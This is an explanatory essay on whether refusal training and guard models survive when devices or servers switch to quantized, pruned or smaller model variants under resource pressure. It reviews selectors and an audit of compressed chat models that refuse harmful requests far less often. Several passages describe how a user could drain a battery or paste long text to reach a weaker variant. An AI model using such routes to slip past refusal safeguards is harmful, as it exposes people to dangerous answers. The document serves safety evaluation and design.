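# Do an AI system's safeguards hold for every model variant it may run when resources change?

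## Model variants, safeguards and what consistency means

A large AI model uses more energy per word than a small one, so an assistant that runs on a phone can store both, run the large one while the phone is charging and switch to the small one when the battery runs low. Guégain and Coignion (2026) propose this arrangement in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, after measuring the energy use of 18 models on a Pixel 8 and 17 of them on an iPhone 14. In their example, the phone runs a Qwen 3 model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training, also called weights) on a full battery, and a Llama 3.2 model from Meta with 1 billion as the charge falls. The user keeps typing in the same window and may not be told of the change.

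Before a release, developers usually check that an assistant declines harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. If a developer ran that check only on the Qwen model, the Llama model's behaviour on the same requests would be unknown until someone tested it, because it comes from another company and went through different safety training. Guégain and Coignion compared their models on energy and on accuracy, which they measured as the mean score on four benchmarks covering common-sense reasoning, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. None of the four measures refusals of harmful requests. An energy study doesn't need to measure them, but an app that used its ranking to choose between models would have no information on refusals.

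A variant is one runnable configuration of a system, meaning a particular set of weights, numerical precision, cache format and token budget (the last two are explained below). The reference model is the variant on which the developer originally evaluated safety, usually the one at full precision. The model family is the set of all variants that one deployed system may run, and it can include products of several companies, as in the phone example. The selector is the scheduler, router or rule that picks a variant at runtime. *CarbonCall* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a small computer board, in which the selector starts with an 8-bit copy of a model and moves to a 4-bit copy when speed drops too far. A reachable variant is one that the selector can pick under some resource condition that may occur. A safeguard is any behaviour or component meant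 to prevent harm, such as refusal, a separate model that screens requests, or a bound on a controller's error.

Which variants a system can reach depends on the device as well as the selector. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) timed 26 variants, made from nine base models at 4, 8 and 16 bits, on four phones. The same model ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another, and the ranking of precisions by speed also changed between phones. An app that picks the fastest acceptable variant will therefore run different variants on different phones. The reference model may not be reachable at all. The 16-bit models in Guégain and Coignion's study did not fit into either phone's memory and ran only on a server, as a baseline for accuracy, so a safety test of one would cover a model that neither phone could run.

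### How engineers make variants

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. According to Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Inference Unveiled*, a model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs roughly a quarter of that, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, and every weight has to move to one of them. Apple (2025), in a technical report on its language models, gives the rounding rule in this form:

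rounded weight = s × (clamp(round(w/s + z), qmin, qmax) − z)

Here w is the original weight, s is the distance between neighbouring values on the new grid, z is an offset that shifts the grid, and "clamp" limits the result to the range from qmin to qmax. In an example with five made-up weights, z is 0 and the 16 grid positions run from −8 to 7. The weight furthest from zero is −0.91, so placing it seven steps from zero requires s = 0.91/7 = 0.13.

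| Original weight | Divided by 0.13 | Rounded | Times 0.13 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4.77 | 5 | 0.65 | +0.03 |
| −0.35 | −2.69 | −3 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.13 | +0.05 |
| −0.91 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.91 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, so the effect of rounding the weights depends on the inputs. If all five inputs are 1, the original weights give −0.53 and the rounded ones −0.52, because the errors nearly cancel. If the inputs are 1, −1, 1, 0 and −1, the original weights give 1.02 and the rounded ones 1.17, because the errors add up instead of cancelling.

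This matters for refusal because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each token by comparing scores computed from a very large number of such sums. If a token that opens a refusal scores barely higher than one that opens an answer, a small error can reverse their order, and the model then answers instead of refusing. The same error has no effect when the refusal token is far ahead. A flip is a prompt that the reference model refuses and a variant answers, or the reverse.

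Coarser grids make larger rounding errors. Apple's 2025 phone model uses 2 bits per weight, which allows only four values, spaced like −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Scaled to fit the five weights in the table, that grid would turn 0.62 into 0.91 and both 0.08 and 0.03 into 0.30. Apple limits the loss with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Post-training quantization takes less compute because it only rounds a finished model.

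Using fewer bits does not always save energy. Guégain and Coignion found that 4-bit models used the least energy per token on both phones, even compared with 2-bit models, and that moving from 2 bits to 4 roughly doubled accuracy on average. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) compared two 4-bit formats and found that the more compact one helped large models fit into memory but did not improve battery life. A phone low on memory may therefore need a different variant from one low on battery, so testing under only one of these conditions can miss the variant users get under the other.

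Pruning deletes weights. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights across the network, which preserves accuracy well but leaves an irregular pattern of gaps that needs special software or hardware. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, and the result can be used directly on ordinary chips. Yuan and colleagues note that it can reduce performance more, because it removes larger and possibly more critical parts. Pruning can also weaken refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), pruning small models by depth cut their refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%.

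Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Apple first trained its phone model on about 14 trillion tokens, expanded a copy of it into a larger teacher, and then retrained the phone model on the last tenth of the tokens to match the teacher's outputs. What the student learns from the teacher depends on the training examples. If few of them contain harmful requests, the student sees few refusals, even if the teacher refuses reliably. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, reports that distillation and later training may systematically degrade safety.

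A single network can also contain smaller ones. Xun, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Resource Management for Embedded Machine Learning*, divided an image classifier into four groups of channels and trained them one after another, so that the device could run 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the network and switch between these settings without retraining. They describe the classifier shrinking as a second program takes over the chip's fastest processor, a third takes over the next fastest and the temperature then passes its limit. Google's Gemma 3n applies this idea to language models. Its larger version, E4B, contains the smaller E2B, and developers can extract intermediate sizes from it by narrowing some layers and skipping others. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, described switching between E4B and E2B according to device load as a future capability.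 According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, an app can also leave out the parameters for sound or images and load them at runtime if the device has room.

By 2026 a mass-market assistant used this kind of elasticity. Apple's third generation of models includes a phone model with 20 billion parameters, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, depending on the use case. The phone keeps the full set in flash storage and loads a selection into working memory for each prompt. Whether to call each selection a variant is partly a matter of convenience, but the weights that produce the answer differ between selections.

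Engineers also quantize the KV cache to save memory. For every token in a conversation, each layer of a language model computes two vectors, a key and a value, and the cache stores them for the model to read when it produces later tokens. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the device cannot free that memory until the answer is complete. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, Yuan and colleagues calculate that the cache takes up most of the memory once the text exceeds about 50,000 tokens. Apple's 2025 models keep the cache at 8 bits. *One Million Tokens in 20GB* (2026) reduces the values to 2 bits, so a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory can handle more than a million tokens. Quantizing the cache does not change the weights, but it makes the stored keys and values less precise, including those for any safety instructions the developer placed at the start of the conversation.

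A token budget limits how many tokens a model may generate for one request. It matters most for models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, since a short budget may cut off the reasoning that would have identified a request as harmful. Apple's 2025 phone model has a comparable setting for input. It can represent an image with 144 tokens or, in its "rapid mode", with nine. Apple recommends the rapid mode for tasks that need only a high-level understanding of the image, so it is probably unsuitable for detecting something dangerous in a small corner of a photograph.

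The last option is a separate smaller model with its own training, like the Llama model in the opening example. Phones have little room for anything else. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones in 2026 could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* describes distilled models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as the only workable choice when saving battery matters most.

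Because these choices combine, the number of variants in a family multiplies. Guégain and Coignion's three model series, each in two sizes and at three precisions, make 18 configurations. A choice of two cache formats and three token budgets would raise the total to 108, so a safety test of only one configuration would leave 107 untested.

### Which safeguards a switch of variant can touch

Developers train refusal into a model after its general training, using example dialogues, human feedback and related methods. Refusal therefore depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) looks for the weights responsible by transplanting parts of a safety-trained model into a counterpart without safety training. Its results point to the MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) and to blocks in the middle of the network.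 If that is right, a pruning method that removes middle layers because general accuracy barely suffers may also remove much of the refusal behaviour. Quantization shifts nearly every weight a little, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that even such untargeted changes may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. These findings can help a developer predict where safeguards might weaken, but not by how much in a given variant. Accuracy scores can't measure that either, according to the audit *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026).

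Other safeguards run outside the model, such as a word filter, a guard model that stops harmful requests and replies, or a permission system that requires the user's consent before the assistant sends money. Apple uses both kinds and mentions safety training in several languages alongside language-specific guard models. Switching chat models doesn't change an outside safeguard's own code or weights. If the guard model blocks a request before it reaches the chat model, it does so regardless of which variant is running.

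Switching variants can still affect safeguards outside the model. A guard model on a phone shares battery and memory with the chat model, and if a selector compresses or skips the guard when these run low, the guard has variants of its own to test. A guard that screens replies also receives different text after a switch, because a smaller model phrases things differently and makes different mistakes. Written safety instructions at the start of a conversation stay the same for every variant, but they work only as far as the variant follows them, so their effect can change with the weights, the precision or the cache. A fixed permission check is the outside safeguard least exposed to a switch, because it neither runs on the model's weights nor depends on how the model words its output.

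### Three strengths of consistency

"The safeguards hold for every variant" can mean at least three things. For refusal, all three can be stated in terms of the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

- Threshold: every reachable variant has a refusal rate of at least some fixed value, say 90%.
- Margin: no reachable variant has a refusal rate that falls short of the reference model's by more than a set amount, say 2 percentage points.
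- Agreement: every reachable variant makes the same decision as the reference model on every input.

The same scheme works for other kinds of systems. For a controller, the threshold would be a maximum error, the margin would be a maximum increase in error over the reference, and agreement would mean giving the same command in every situation.

The table shows how one of the three can hold when another does not. Each row gives results for a hypothetical reference model and one variant, tested on the same 100 harmful prompts. The threshold is 90 refusals and the margin is 2.

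| Situation | Reference refuses | Variant refuses | Threshold | Margin | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop from a high level | 99 | 91 | met | broken | broken |
| Small drop from a low level | 80 | 79 | broken | met | broken |
| Identical decisions, weak model | 60 | the same 60 | broken | met | met |
| Equal rates, different prompts | 95 | 95 | met | met | broken |

A developer who checks only the threshold will not notice that the variant in the top row answers nine harmful prompts where the reference answers one. Checking only the margin will pass a family in which every model is weak. Perfect agreement doesn't rule this out either, because a variant can match a weak reference exactly. In the bottom row, both models answer five prompts, so the paired shift (the difference between their rates on the same prompts) is zero. But if the two sets of five don't overlap, someone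 who tries each request once on a full battery and once on a low one gets answers to ten prompts.

If two models make identical decisions on a set of prompts, they have identical refusal rates on it, so agreement implies the margin for that set. This helps little in practice because nobody can test every input, and agreement on a sample of everyday requests doesn't show whether the models agree on rare harmful ones. Recording only whether a model refuses or answers also misses differences between answers. Two variants may both answer a question about medication while only one of them gives a dangerous dose. A variant also breaks agreement when it improves on the reference model by refusing a harmful prompt that the reference wrongly answers. Anyone who has to promise users a minimum level of protection needs the threshold. Someone who has already accepted the reference model and wants to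 know how much worse compression makes it needs the margin. Agreement is needed where people can move between variants and exploit the weaknesses of each.

A model can also pass the threshold by refusing everything, which would make it useless. The unpruned Qwen model in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones, so tests of any of the three properties should include harmless prompts.

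### Averages and the worst reachable variant

A hypothetical company has three model variants, with A as the reference model. It measures all three and wants to publish one figure.

| Variant (invented) | Energy per request | Refusal rate | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 joules | 97% | 90% |
| B | 3 joules | 96% | 9% |
| C | 1.2 joules | 70% | 1% |

The traffic-weighted average refusal rate is 0.90 × 97 + 0.09 × 96 + 0.01 × 70 = 96.6%, less than half a point below A's. With a threshold of 90% and a margin of 2 points, A and B pass both tests and C fails both. These rates don't show whether A and B refuse the same prompts. A answers 3 harmful prompts in 100 and B answers 4. If A's three are among B's four, there is one flip per 100 prompts. If the two sets don't overlap, there are seven.

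The average doesn't fairly describe each user's protection because the selector assigns variants by available energy, not at random, and shortages affect many people at once or one person for a long time. One per cent of a week is about 100 minutes. If the selector runs C for everyone during those 100 minutes, say because a battery-backed site has lost its mains supply, everyone's refusal rate for that time is 70% rather than the average of 96.6%. On phones, the one per cent may consist mostly of people with old batteries, who would get C every day. A user can also let the battery run down on purpose to try to get an answer that A refuses.

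The average also changes with the traffic. If a cold winter shifted the shares to 50%, 30% and 20%, the average would fall to 91.3% although no model had changed. The lowest rate in the family would stay at 70%. It would rise only if the company repaired C or made it unreachable, for example by having the selector stop at B and, as a fallback, ask the user to plug in the phone. The relevant figure is therefore the rate for the worst reachable variant, not for the worst one the company has ever built.

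The average refusal rate is still useful because it determines the total amount of harm. If a million harmful requests were spread across the variants like the rest of the traffic, A would answer 27,000, B 3,600 and C 3,000. Raising C's refusal rate to 96% would reduce the total only from 33,600 to 31,000, so a company that wanted to reduce the total would do better to work on A. But even if that work succeeded completely, the people who depend on C would still have a variant that refuses only 70% of harmful requests. A safety report on such a family therefore has to give the refusal rate of the worst reachable variant beside the average.

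## How systems choose a variant when energy, memory or time is short

A selector usually works in a loop. It measures the available resources, predicts how much time and energy each variant would use, discards the variants that would exceed a limit and picks the best of the rest. After the request, it compares the prediction with the actual time and energy used and starts again. Engineers call this kind of choice constrained optimization because it maximizes one quantity, usually accuracy, while keeping others within limits.

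The hypothetical company's three variants can serve as an example, with invented times and accuracy scores added.

| Variant (invented) | Time per request | Energy per request | Accuracy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 s | 8 J | 85% | 97% |
| B | 0.9 s | 3 J | 80% | 96% |
| C | 0.4 s | 1.2 J | 72% | 70% |

Suppose every answer must arrive within 2.5 seconds. Under a limit of 4 joules, A uses too much energy, and the selector picks B over C because B is more accurate. Under a limit of 2 joules, only C qualifies. The selector can also pick C under the 4-joule limit. If another app slows the phone so that each request takes 1.5 times as long at the same power, B needs 4.5 joules and exceeds the limit. A company that used only battery levels to work out which variants could run would miss this case.

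Real answers use far more energy than these. In *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026), Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, used about 405 joules for a 538-token answer. At that rate, 8 joules would produce roughly ten tokens.

A variant's energy use is hard to measure. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), commercial phones typically have no hardware for measuring the power of a single component, such as the chip that runs the model, and there are too many models to profile each one in advance. Predictions also go out of date as conditions change. *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) ranked quantization methods by energy per token and found that the ranking changed with the number of requests per second. On a busy server, a selector that relies on measurements from a quiet one may therefore pick a variant its designers did not expect.

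### Selectors for image and text tasks

In *ALERT*, Wan, Santriaji and colleagues (2019) built a selector that chooses a neural network and a processor power cap together. They first measured 42 image classifiers on one server. The slowest took almost 18 times as long as the fastest, the least accurate made about 7.8 times as many errors as the most accurate, and energy use varied more than twentyfold. No classifier was both the fastest and the most accurate, so the best choice depended on the deadline and the energy budget.

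ALERT estimates the time for every combination of network and power cap, including those it has not used recently, by adjusting times measured in advance testing. If the last input took 1.5 times as long as the same combination took in testing, ALERT multiplies all its stored times by about 1.5. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, smooths this factor and tracks how much it varies.

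Variation in running time affects which network ALERT picks. Wan and colleagues give an example with two networks. The larger has an accuracy of 0.98 and a 97% chance of finishing on time, and the smaller has an accuracy of 0.95 and a 99.9% chance. If a late answer counts as worthless, the expected accuracies are 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951 and 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.949, so ALERT picks the larger. When timing becomes erratic, the chances of finishing on time fall to 95% and 99.5%. The expected accuracies are then 0.931 and 0.945 (the paper prints 0.941 for the first, which doesn't alter the choice), so ALERT switches to the smaller network. Uncertainty about a shortage can therefore trigger a switch even if the larger network would have finished in time.

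Wan and colleagues tested ALERT on a laptop, a server and a graphics processor, with and without other programs competing for the hardware. They report over 13% less energy use and 27% less error than with methods that adapt only the network or only the power setting. Compared with an ideal selector that predicts perfectly, ALERT used 3% more energy in one task and made 2% more errors in the other. In *Dynamic DNNs Meet Runtime Resource Management on Mobile and Embedded Platforms*, Xun, Hare and colleagues (2022) also adjusted the network and hardware together, and used 16.5% less energy than Linux's standard power management at similar speed.

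Lou, Xun and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic-OFA*, started from one large image classifier that contains about 2 × 10¹⁹ smaller networks. Searching these on the device would take minutes to hours, so they searched in advance and kept 13, six for the graphics processor and seven for the main processor. In one experiment, they tightened the time limit per image from 65 to 40 milliseconds, and the selector switched from level 6, the most accurate network, to level 2, which lowered accuracy by 4.13%. It moved back up when they relaxed the limit to 55 milliseconds.

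The selector looks up the right level in a table when no other program is using the graphics processor. When it shares the processor, the times stored in the table no longer apply, so it measures the actual times and changes level step by step until they meet the limit. It averages over several images before it acts, so it takes one to two seconds to react. During that time the old network keeps running and may miss its deadlines.

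*DNNShifter* (Eccles, Rodgers and colleagues, 2023) keeps a set of pruned networks compressed in memory and unpacks one when needed. Its selector tracks how many requests the device completes per second. If that number falls, which suggests that the device is overloaded, the selector switches to the next smaller network. If it rises, the selector can switch to the next larger one. Choosing and unpacking a network took 43 milliseconds on average, compared with 512 for Dynamic-OFA on the same machine. Lou and colleagues, who developed Dynamic-OFA, had measured 73 milliseconds per switch on their own hardware. DNNShifter starts with the network of median size, so if a developer had evaluated safety only on the largest, users would start on a variant whose safety had not been evaluated, even without a shortage.

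These systems choose from a short list of variants that a developer could test in full. *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems* (Calle-Ortiz, Guan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes networks for wearable devices with a threshold that can take any value in a range, so a developer can test only a sample of the variants. Each unit in the network sends a pulse when its input passes the threshold, and raising the threshold saves energy by reducing the number of pulses. Calle-Ortiz and colleagues vary the threshold at random during training to make the network less sensitive to it.

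### Language models that change precision under load

Servers run short of memory and time when many people send requests at once. In *NestedFP*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) examined a day of traffic to Microsoft's language-model service and found that requests rose or fell by a factor of 3.2 within a minute. Starting more servers takes minutes or longer. According to *OServe* (2026), fully reloading a large model also takes minutes. Systems that react within seconds therefore keep several precisions of the model ready in memory.

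Lee and colleagues store each 16-bit weight as two 8-bit halves. The server reads both halves when traffic is low and only the upper half when traffic is high, so it has two variants but needs memory for only one. In a test with 60 seconds of recorded traffic, the 16-bit model exceeded the time limit per token for 19 seconds and the 8-bit model for 8 seconds. When the server switched between them, it also exceeded the limit for 8 seconds, but it ran the 16-bit model over 68% of the time. The rest of the time, users got the 8-bit model because other people were using the server heavily, even though their own devices and requests hadn't changed.

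*MorphServe* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) replaces individual layers of a model while the model is writing an answer. It starts swapping when a measurement passes a preset threshold, for example when the KV cache fills more than 85% of its memory or requests wait longer than 100 milliseconds. Swapping one layer for its 4-bit copy takes about 6 milliseconds, and the system restores the full-precision layer when the load falls. This reduced violations of the latency targets by 92.45% on average, compared with running at full precision throughout.

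Swapping layers partway through an answer makes testing harder. MorphServe swaps layers in an order worked out in advance, so a model with 32 layers and one low-precision copy of each would have 33 states, from no layers swapped to all of them. Without a fixed order, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion. But testing each of the 33 states on complete answers would not cover an answer that passes through several states, because after a swap the model still reads keys and values that the full-precision layers computed.

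The user's own text can also cause a switch. As a conversation gets longer, the model spends more time reading its cache, which leaves less time to read the weights. *The Price of Precision* (2026) therefore lowers the precision of the weights as the text grows. This schedule missed a target of 60 milliseconds per token on one of 1,536 steps, compared with 18 for a fixed 6-bit model. But the fixed model was slightly faster on average, and its outputs stayed closer to those of the 8-bit version. With a length-based schedule, a user may be able to get a lower-precision variant just by pasting in a long document before a harmful request. *FlexQuant* (2025) instead changes precision from token to token, based on how uncertain the model is about the text, and reports a 1.3-fold speed-up.

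### What the selection rules leave out

The table shows what each rule responds to and what it tries to preserve.

| System | What triggers a switch | What the rule tries to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Deadlines, energy budget, competing programs | Average accuracy |
| Dynamic-OFA | Time limit per image, competing programs | Accuracy on a standard image set |
| DNNShifter | Trend in completed requests per second | Accuracy, using model size as a guide |
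| NestedFP | Number of requests | Accuracy, by using 16 bits when traffic allows |
| MorphServe | Cache memory, waiting time | Similarity to the full-precision model's output |
| *The Price of Precision* | Length of the text | Estimated accuracy |

None of these rules includes a refusal rate or any other measure of a safeguard. The image classifiers have no refusals to measure, but the rules for the language-model systems leave out such measures too. Lee and colleagues, for instance, compared their two precisions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Routers that send easy requests to a smaller language model also typically weigh answer quality against cost.

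Selecting for similarity comes closest to a safety check, because it favours agreement with the reference model. However, MorphServe ranks layers by how little replacing them changes the overall output. As with pruning, the layers with the least effect could include some that matter mainly for refusal, especially if few of the texts used for the ranking contain harmful requests.

Resource limits can also determine which safeguard runs. *Mobile AI Factory* filters phone configurations by memory, reading speed, writing speed and energy. One of its test cases is a spam check in a messaging app, with limits of 512 megabytes and 10.1 joules. With a tighter limit, the user would get a different spam filter.

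Wan and colleagues acknowledge that ALERT "does not explicitly model safety requirements". They suggest that users who value safety could set a high accuracy requirement or remove the energy limit. This is reasonable for a network that detects pedestrians, where missing one is both an error and a danger, but it works less well for a chat model. In the invented family, a minimum accuracy of 70% would still allow variant C, which answers 30 of every 100 harmful prompts. Removing the energy limit would help only if the battery could supply the extra energy.

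A developer can add refusal to the rule directly:

maximize accuracy, subject to time ≤ 2.5 s, energy ≤ the current limit, and refusal rate ≥ 95%

The extra condition needs almost no computation at runtime, because each variant's refusal rate is a stored number, like average accuracy in ALERT. Most of the work is measuring the rates beforehand. The selector must treat a variant without a measured rate as failing the condition. Otherwise, it could pick an untested variant because no low rate was recorded for it.

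Including refusal rate in a weighted score is a weaker safeguard than requiring a minimum refusal rate. Suppose the selector adds accuracy and refusal rate, then subtracts k points for each joule. B scores 176 − 3k and C scores 142 − 1.2k, so the selector picks B while k is below about 19. If the designers let k rise as the battery empties, the selector eventually picks C despite its refusal rate of 70%.

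### Saving energy inside a safe interval

Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023), in *SEO*, made safety a condition for saving energy at all. Their system manages the neural networks that process a self-driving car's sensor data, and it treats them in two groups. Critical networks estimate where the car is relative to obstacles. They supply a safety filter, which corrects steering commands that would bring the car too close, and they always run at full power. Normal networks, such as additional object detectors, may save energy for a limited time. The rule for a normal network has four steps:

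1. Find the safe interval, which is how long the car could keep its present steering and speed setting before it became unsafe. The system reads this from a table, using the distance and angle to the obstacle.
2. Divide the interval by a base period, 20 milliseconds in the main experiments, and round down.
3. If the result is larger than the network's own period, skip the network or send its work to a nearby server until just enough time remains for one full run. Otherwise, run the full network every time.
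4. Make the full run in that last slot, then look up a new interval.

A safe interval of 90 milliseconds, for example, contains four full base periods. A detector that normally runs every 20 milliseconds can skip three turns and must run on the fourth, which saves 75% of its energy. One that runs every 40 milliseconds can skip every other turn, which saves 50%. Odema and colleagues report the same percentages for a camera and its detector when the interval lasts four periods. If an obstacle shortens the interval to 30 milliseconds, it contains only one full period, and both detectors must run at every turn.

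Sending work to a server follows the same timetable. If the reply hasn't arrived by the last slot, the car runs its own network and uses resources on both the transmission and the computation. The timetable reserves time for this fallback from the start.

Odema and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated 100-metre road. With the safety filter on and work sent to a server, the detectors used 89.9% less energy when the road was clear and 43.1% less with four obstacles. Without the filter, the savings were 88.6% and 16.8%. The filter helped because it kept the car farther from obstacles, which lengthened the safe intervals.

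These figures measure energy savings much better than they measure safety. The simulator supplied the exact positions of the obstacles, which a real car would have to estimate, and the main averages include only runs that finished without a collision. The formal guarantee also depends on the critical networks running at full power throughout, and SEO's rule doesn't cover a car that can no longer power them.

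A chat model has no comparable safe interval, because a single answer can do harm at any time. A phone could still use the same division into two groups, keeping its full guard model and permission checks while it switches to a smaller chat model.

### When no variant is admissible

With a refusal floor of 95%, the system still selects A at a limit of 10 joules and B at a limit of 4 joules. At 2 joules, no variant qualifies, because A and B use too much energy and C's refusal rate is below the floor. The developer has to decide in advance what the system does in that case.

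A system that cannot meet every requirement can exceed a limit. In this situation, ALERT prioritizes latency, then accuracy, then power, so by default it exceeds the energy limit first. If the 2-joule limit exists only to make the battery last until evening, running B for 3 joules is sensible. This doesn't work if the battery is nearly empty or B doesn't fit into memory. A developer who adds a refusal floor to such a ranking also has to decide where to rank it, because the system will violate a floor ranked below latency whenever time is short.

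If the limit is a hard one, four options remain:

| Option | When it is suitable | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing gets worse in the meantime | A vehicle is moving, or someone needs urgent help |
| Send the request elsewhere | The connection is reliable and the other model meets the floor | The reply may come too late, or the data must stay on the device |
| Reduce the service | The reduced version has passed the same tests | It removes a function that people rely on |
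| Decline | The user can do without an answer | The system has to act, or the user has no other source of help |

A request to draft a birthday message can wait until the phone is charging. But a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 14 to 28 metres even in the one to two seconds that Dynamic-OFA needs to react.

A device can send the request to a server instead, but the server has its own family of models. It may run a lower precision during busy periods, as in NestedFP, or a commercial service may fall back to another model. The minimum safeguards therefore have to hold for every variant that could answer on the server. Sending the request also uses energy, and a phone with a nearly empty battery may lose its connection partway through.

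A system can reduce its service by writing shorter answers. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* found that generating text uses far more energy than reading the prompt, about 94% of the total for Gemma-2-2B. If B followed the same pattern, halving its answers would cut its energy from 3 joules to about 1.6, within the limit. But B's refusal rate would need to be retested at the smaller token budget. A more predictable reduction is to offer only fixed functions, such as setting a timer or showing emergency numbers, with no free text. A car can slow down, which gives each network more time before the next decision.

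Declining to answer prevents a chat model from giving harmful answers, but it can still hurt someone who asks what to do about an overdose and has no other way to find out. A fixed message with an emergency number would need almost no energy and would cover part of that need. A car's controller cannot decline, because if it sends no new command, the car continues with the old one or follows whatever default the engineers built in.

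A moving vehicle therefore needs to start its fallback while it still has enough energy to run it. Braking gently from 50 kilometres per hour, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 4.6 seconds. The detectors in Odema and colleagues' study drew 7 watts for 17 milliseconds per run, or about 0.12 joules. At 50 runs per second, one detector would need about 27 joules during the stop. If the selector let other tasks use that energy, the car could be left without an admissible variant before it stopped.

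## Audits of compressed chat models

An audit compares how a reference model and its variants answer the same prompts. After compressing a chat model, developers often delay this audit and first check whether the compressed copy still does well on ordinary tasks. A good result can seem to show that its safeguards survived too. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar tested whether quality can stand in for safety by measuring both on the same variants.

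### Quality and refusal measured side by side

Kadadekar used six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters: two from Llama 3.2, two from Qwen 2.5, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Each came in up to eight compressed formats. Six of the formats belong to GGUF, a family of file formats common on personal computers. Their names give the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M uses about 4. The other two, AWQ and GPTQ, are 4-bit methods that use sample texts to limit the effects of rounding. AWQ scales the weights beforehand so that the most important ones lose less precision, and GPTQ adjusts other weights to compensate for each rounding error. A few combinations were missing, so the results have 51 rows, covering 45 compressed variants and six reference models.

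Each row covers 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The safety prompts test whether a model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, whether it repeats common falsehoods and whether it relies on stereotypes. Kadadekar classed a variant as a "hidden danger" if its quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine variants met this definition. Mistral-7B in Q2_K narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

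| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
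| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original, but a developer who compared only their quality scores would prefer the copy. The cases at the bottom of the table are less certain, because three of them lie within 2.3 points of the 10-point limit and a different sample of prompts could move them across it.

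The refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by searching for typical phrases and by using another language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to classify the answers. For one variant of Mistral-7B, the two counts differed by 65 points. When Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten variants changed category. The largest losses appear in both counts, but by Gemma's count, no Q3_K_S variant changed by more than 8.18 points, which would take the Llama variant in that format off the list.

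The next table groups the variants by format. "Rejected" is Kadadekar's verdict after all the safety checks, and the last column gives the largest change measured using Gemma.

| Format | Variants | Hidden dangers, including the near case | Rejected | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
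| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

Within GGUF, fewer bits generally meant larger changes. But the largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ were about 20 times as big as those for Q4_K_M, although all three use 4 bits. Even Q2_K, which uses fewer bits, did better than AWQ and GPTQ. Part of the gap may arise because GGUF formats keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The software may also contribute, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in two others, and programs can differ in how they prepare a prompt. Rounding errors alone also don't easily explain an 8-point gain in quality. The results therefore show that these compressed models, run with this software, refused less often, but not how much of the drop came from quantization.

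Kadadekar also tested whether a quality score could at least predict whether safety would rise or fall. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, calculating the correlation for each pair across each model's formats. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. For instance, BERTScore and the refusal rate tended to rise and fall together in three models and to move in opposite directions in the other three. Testing safety only when quality drops might work for the first three models but would miss the safety losses in the others.

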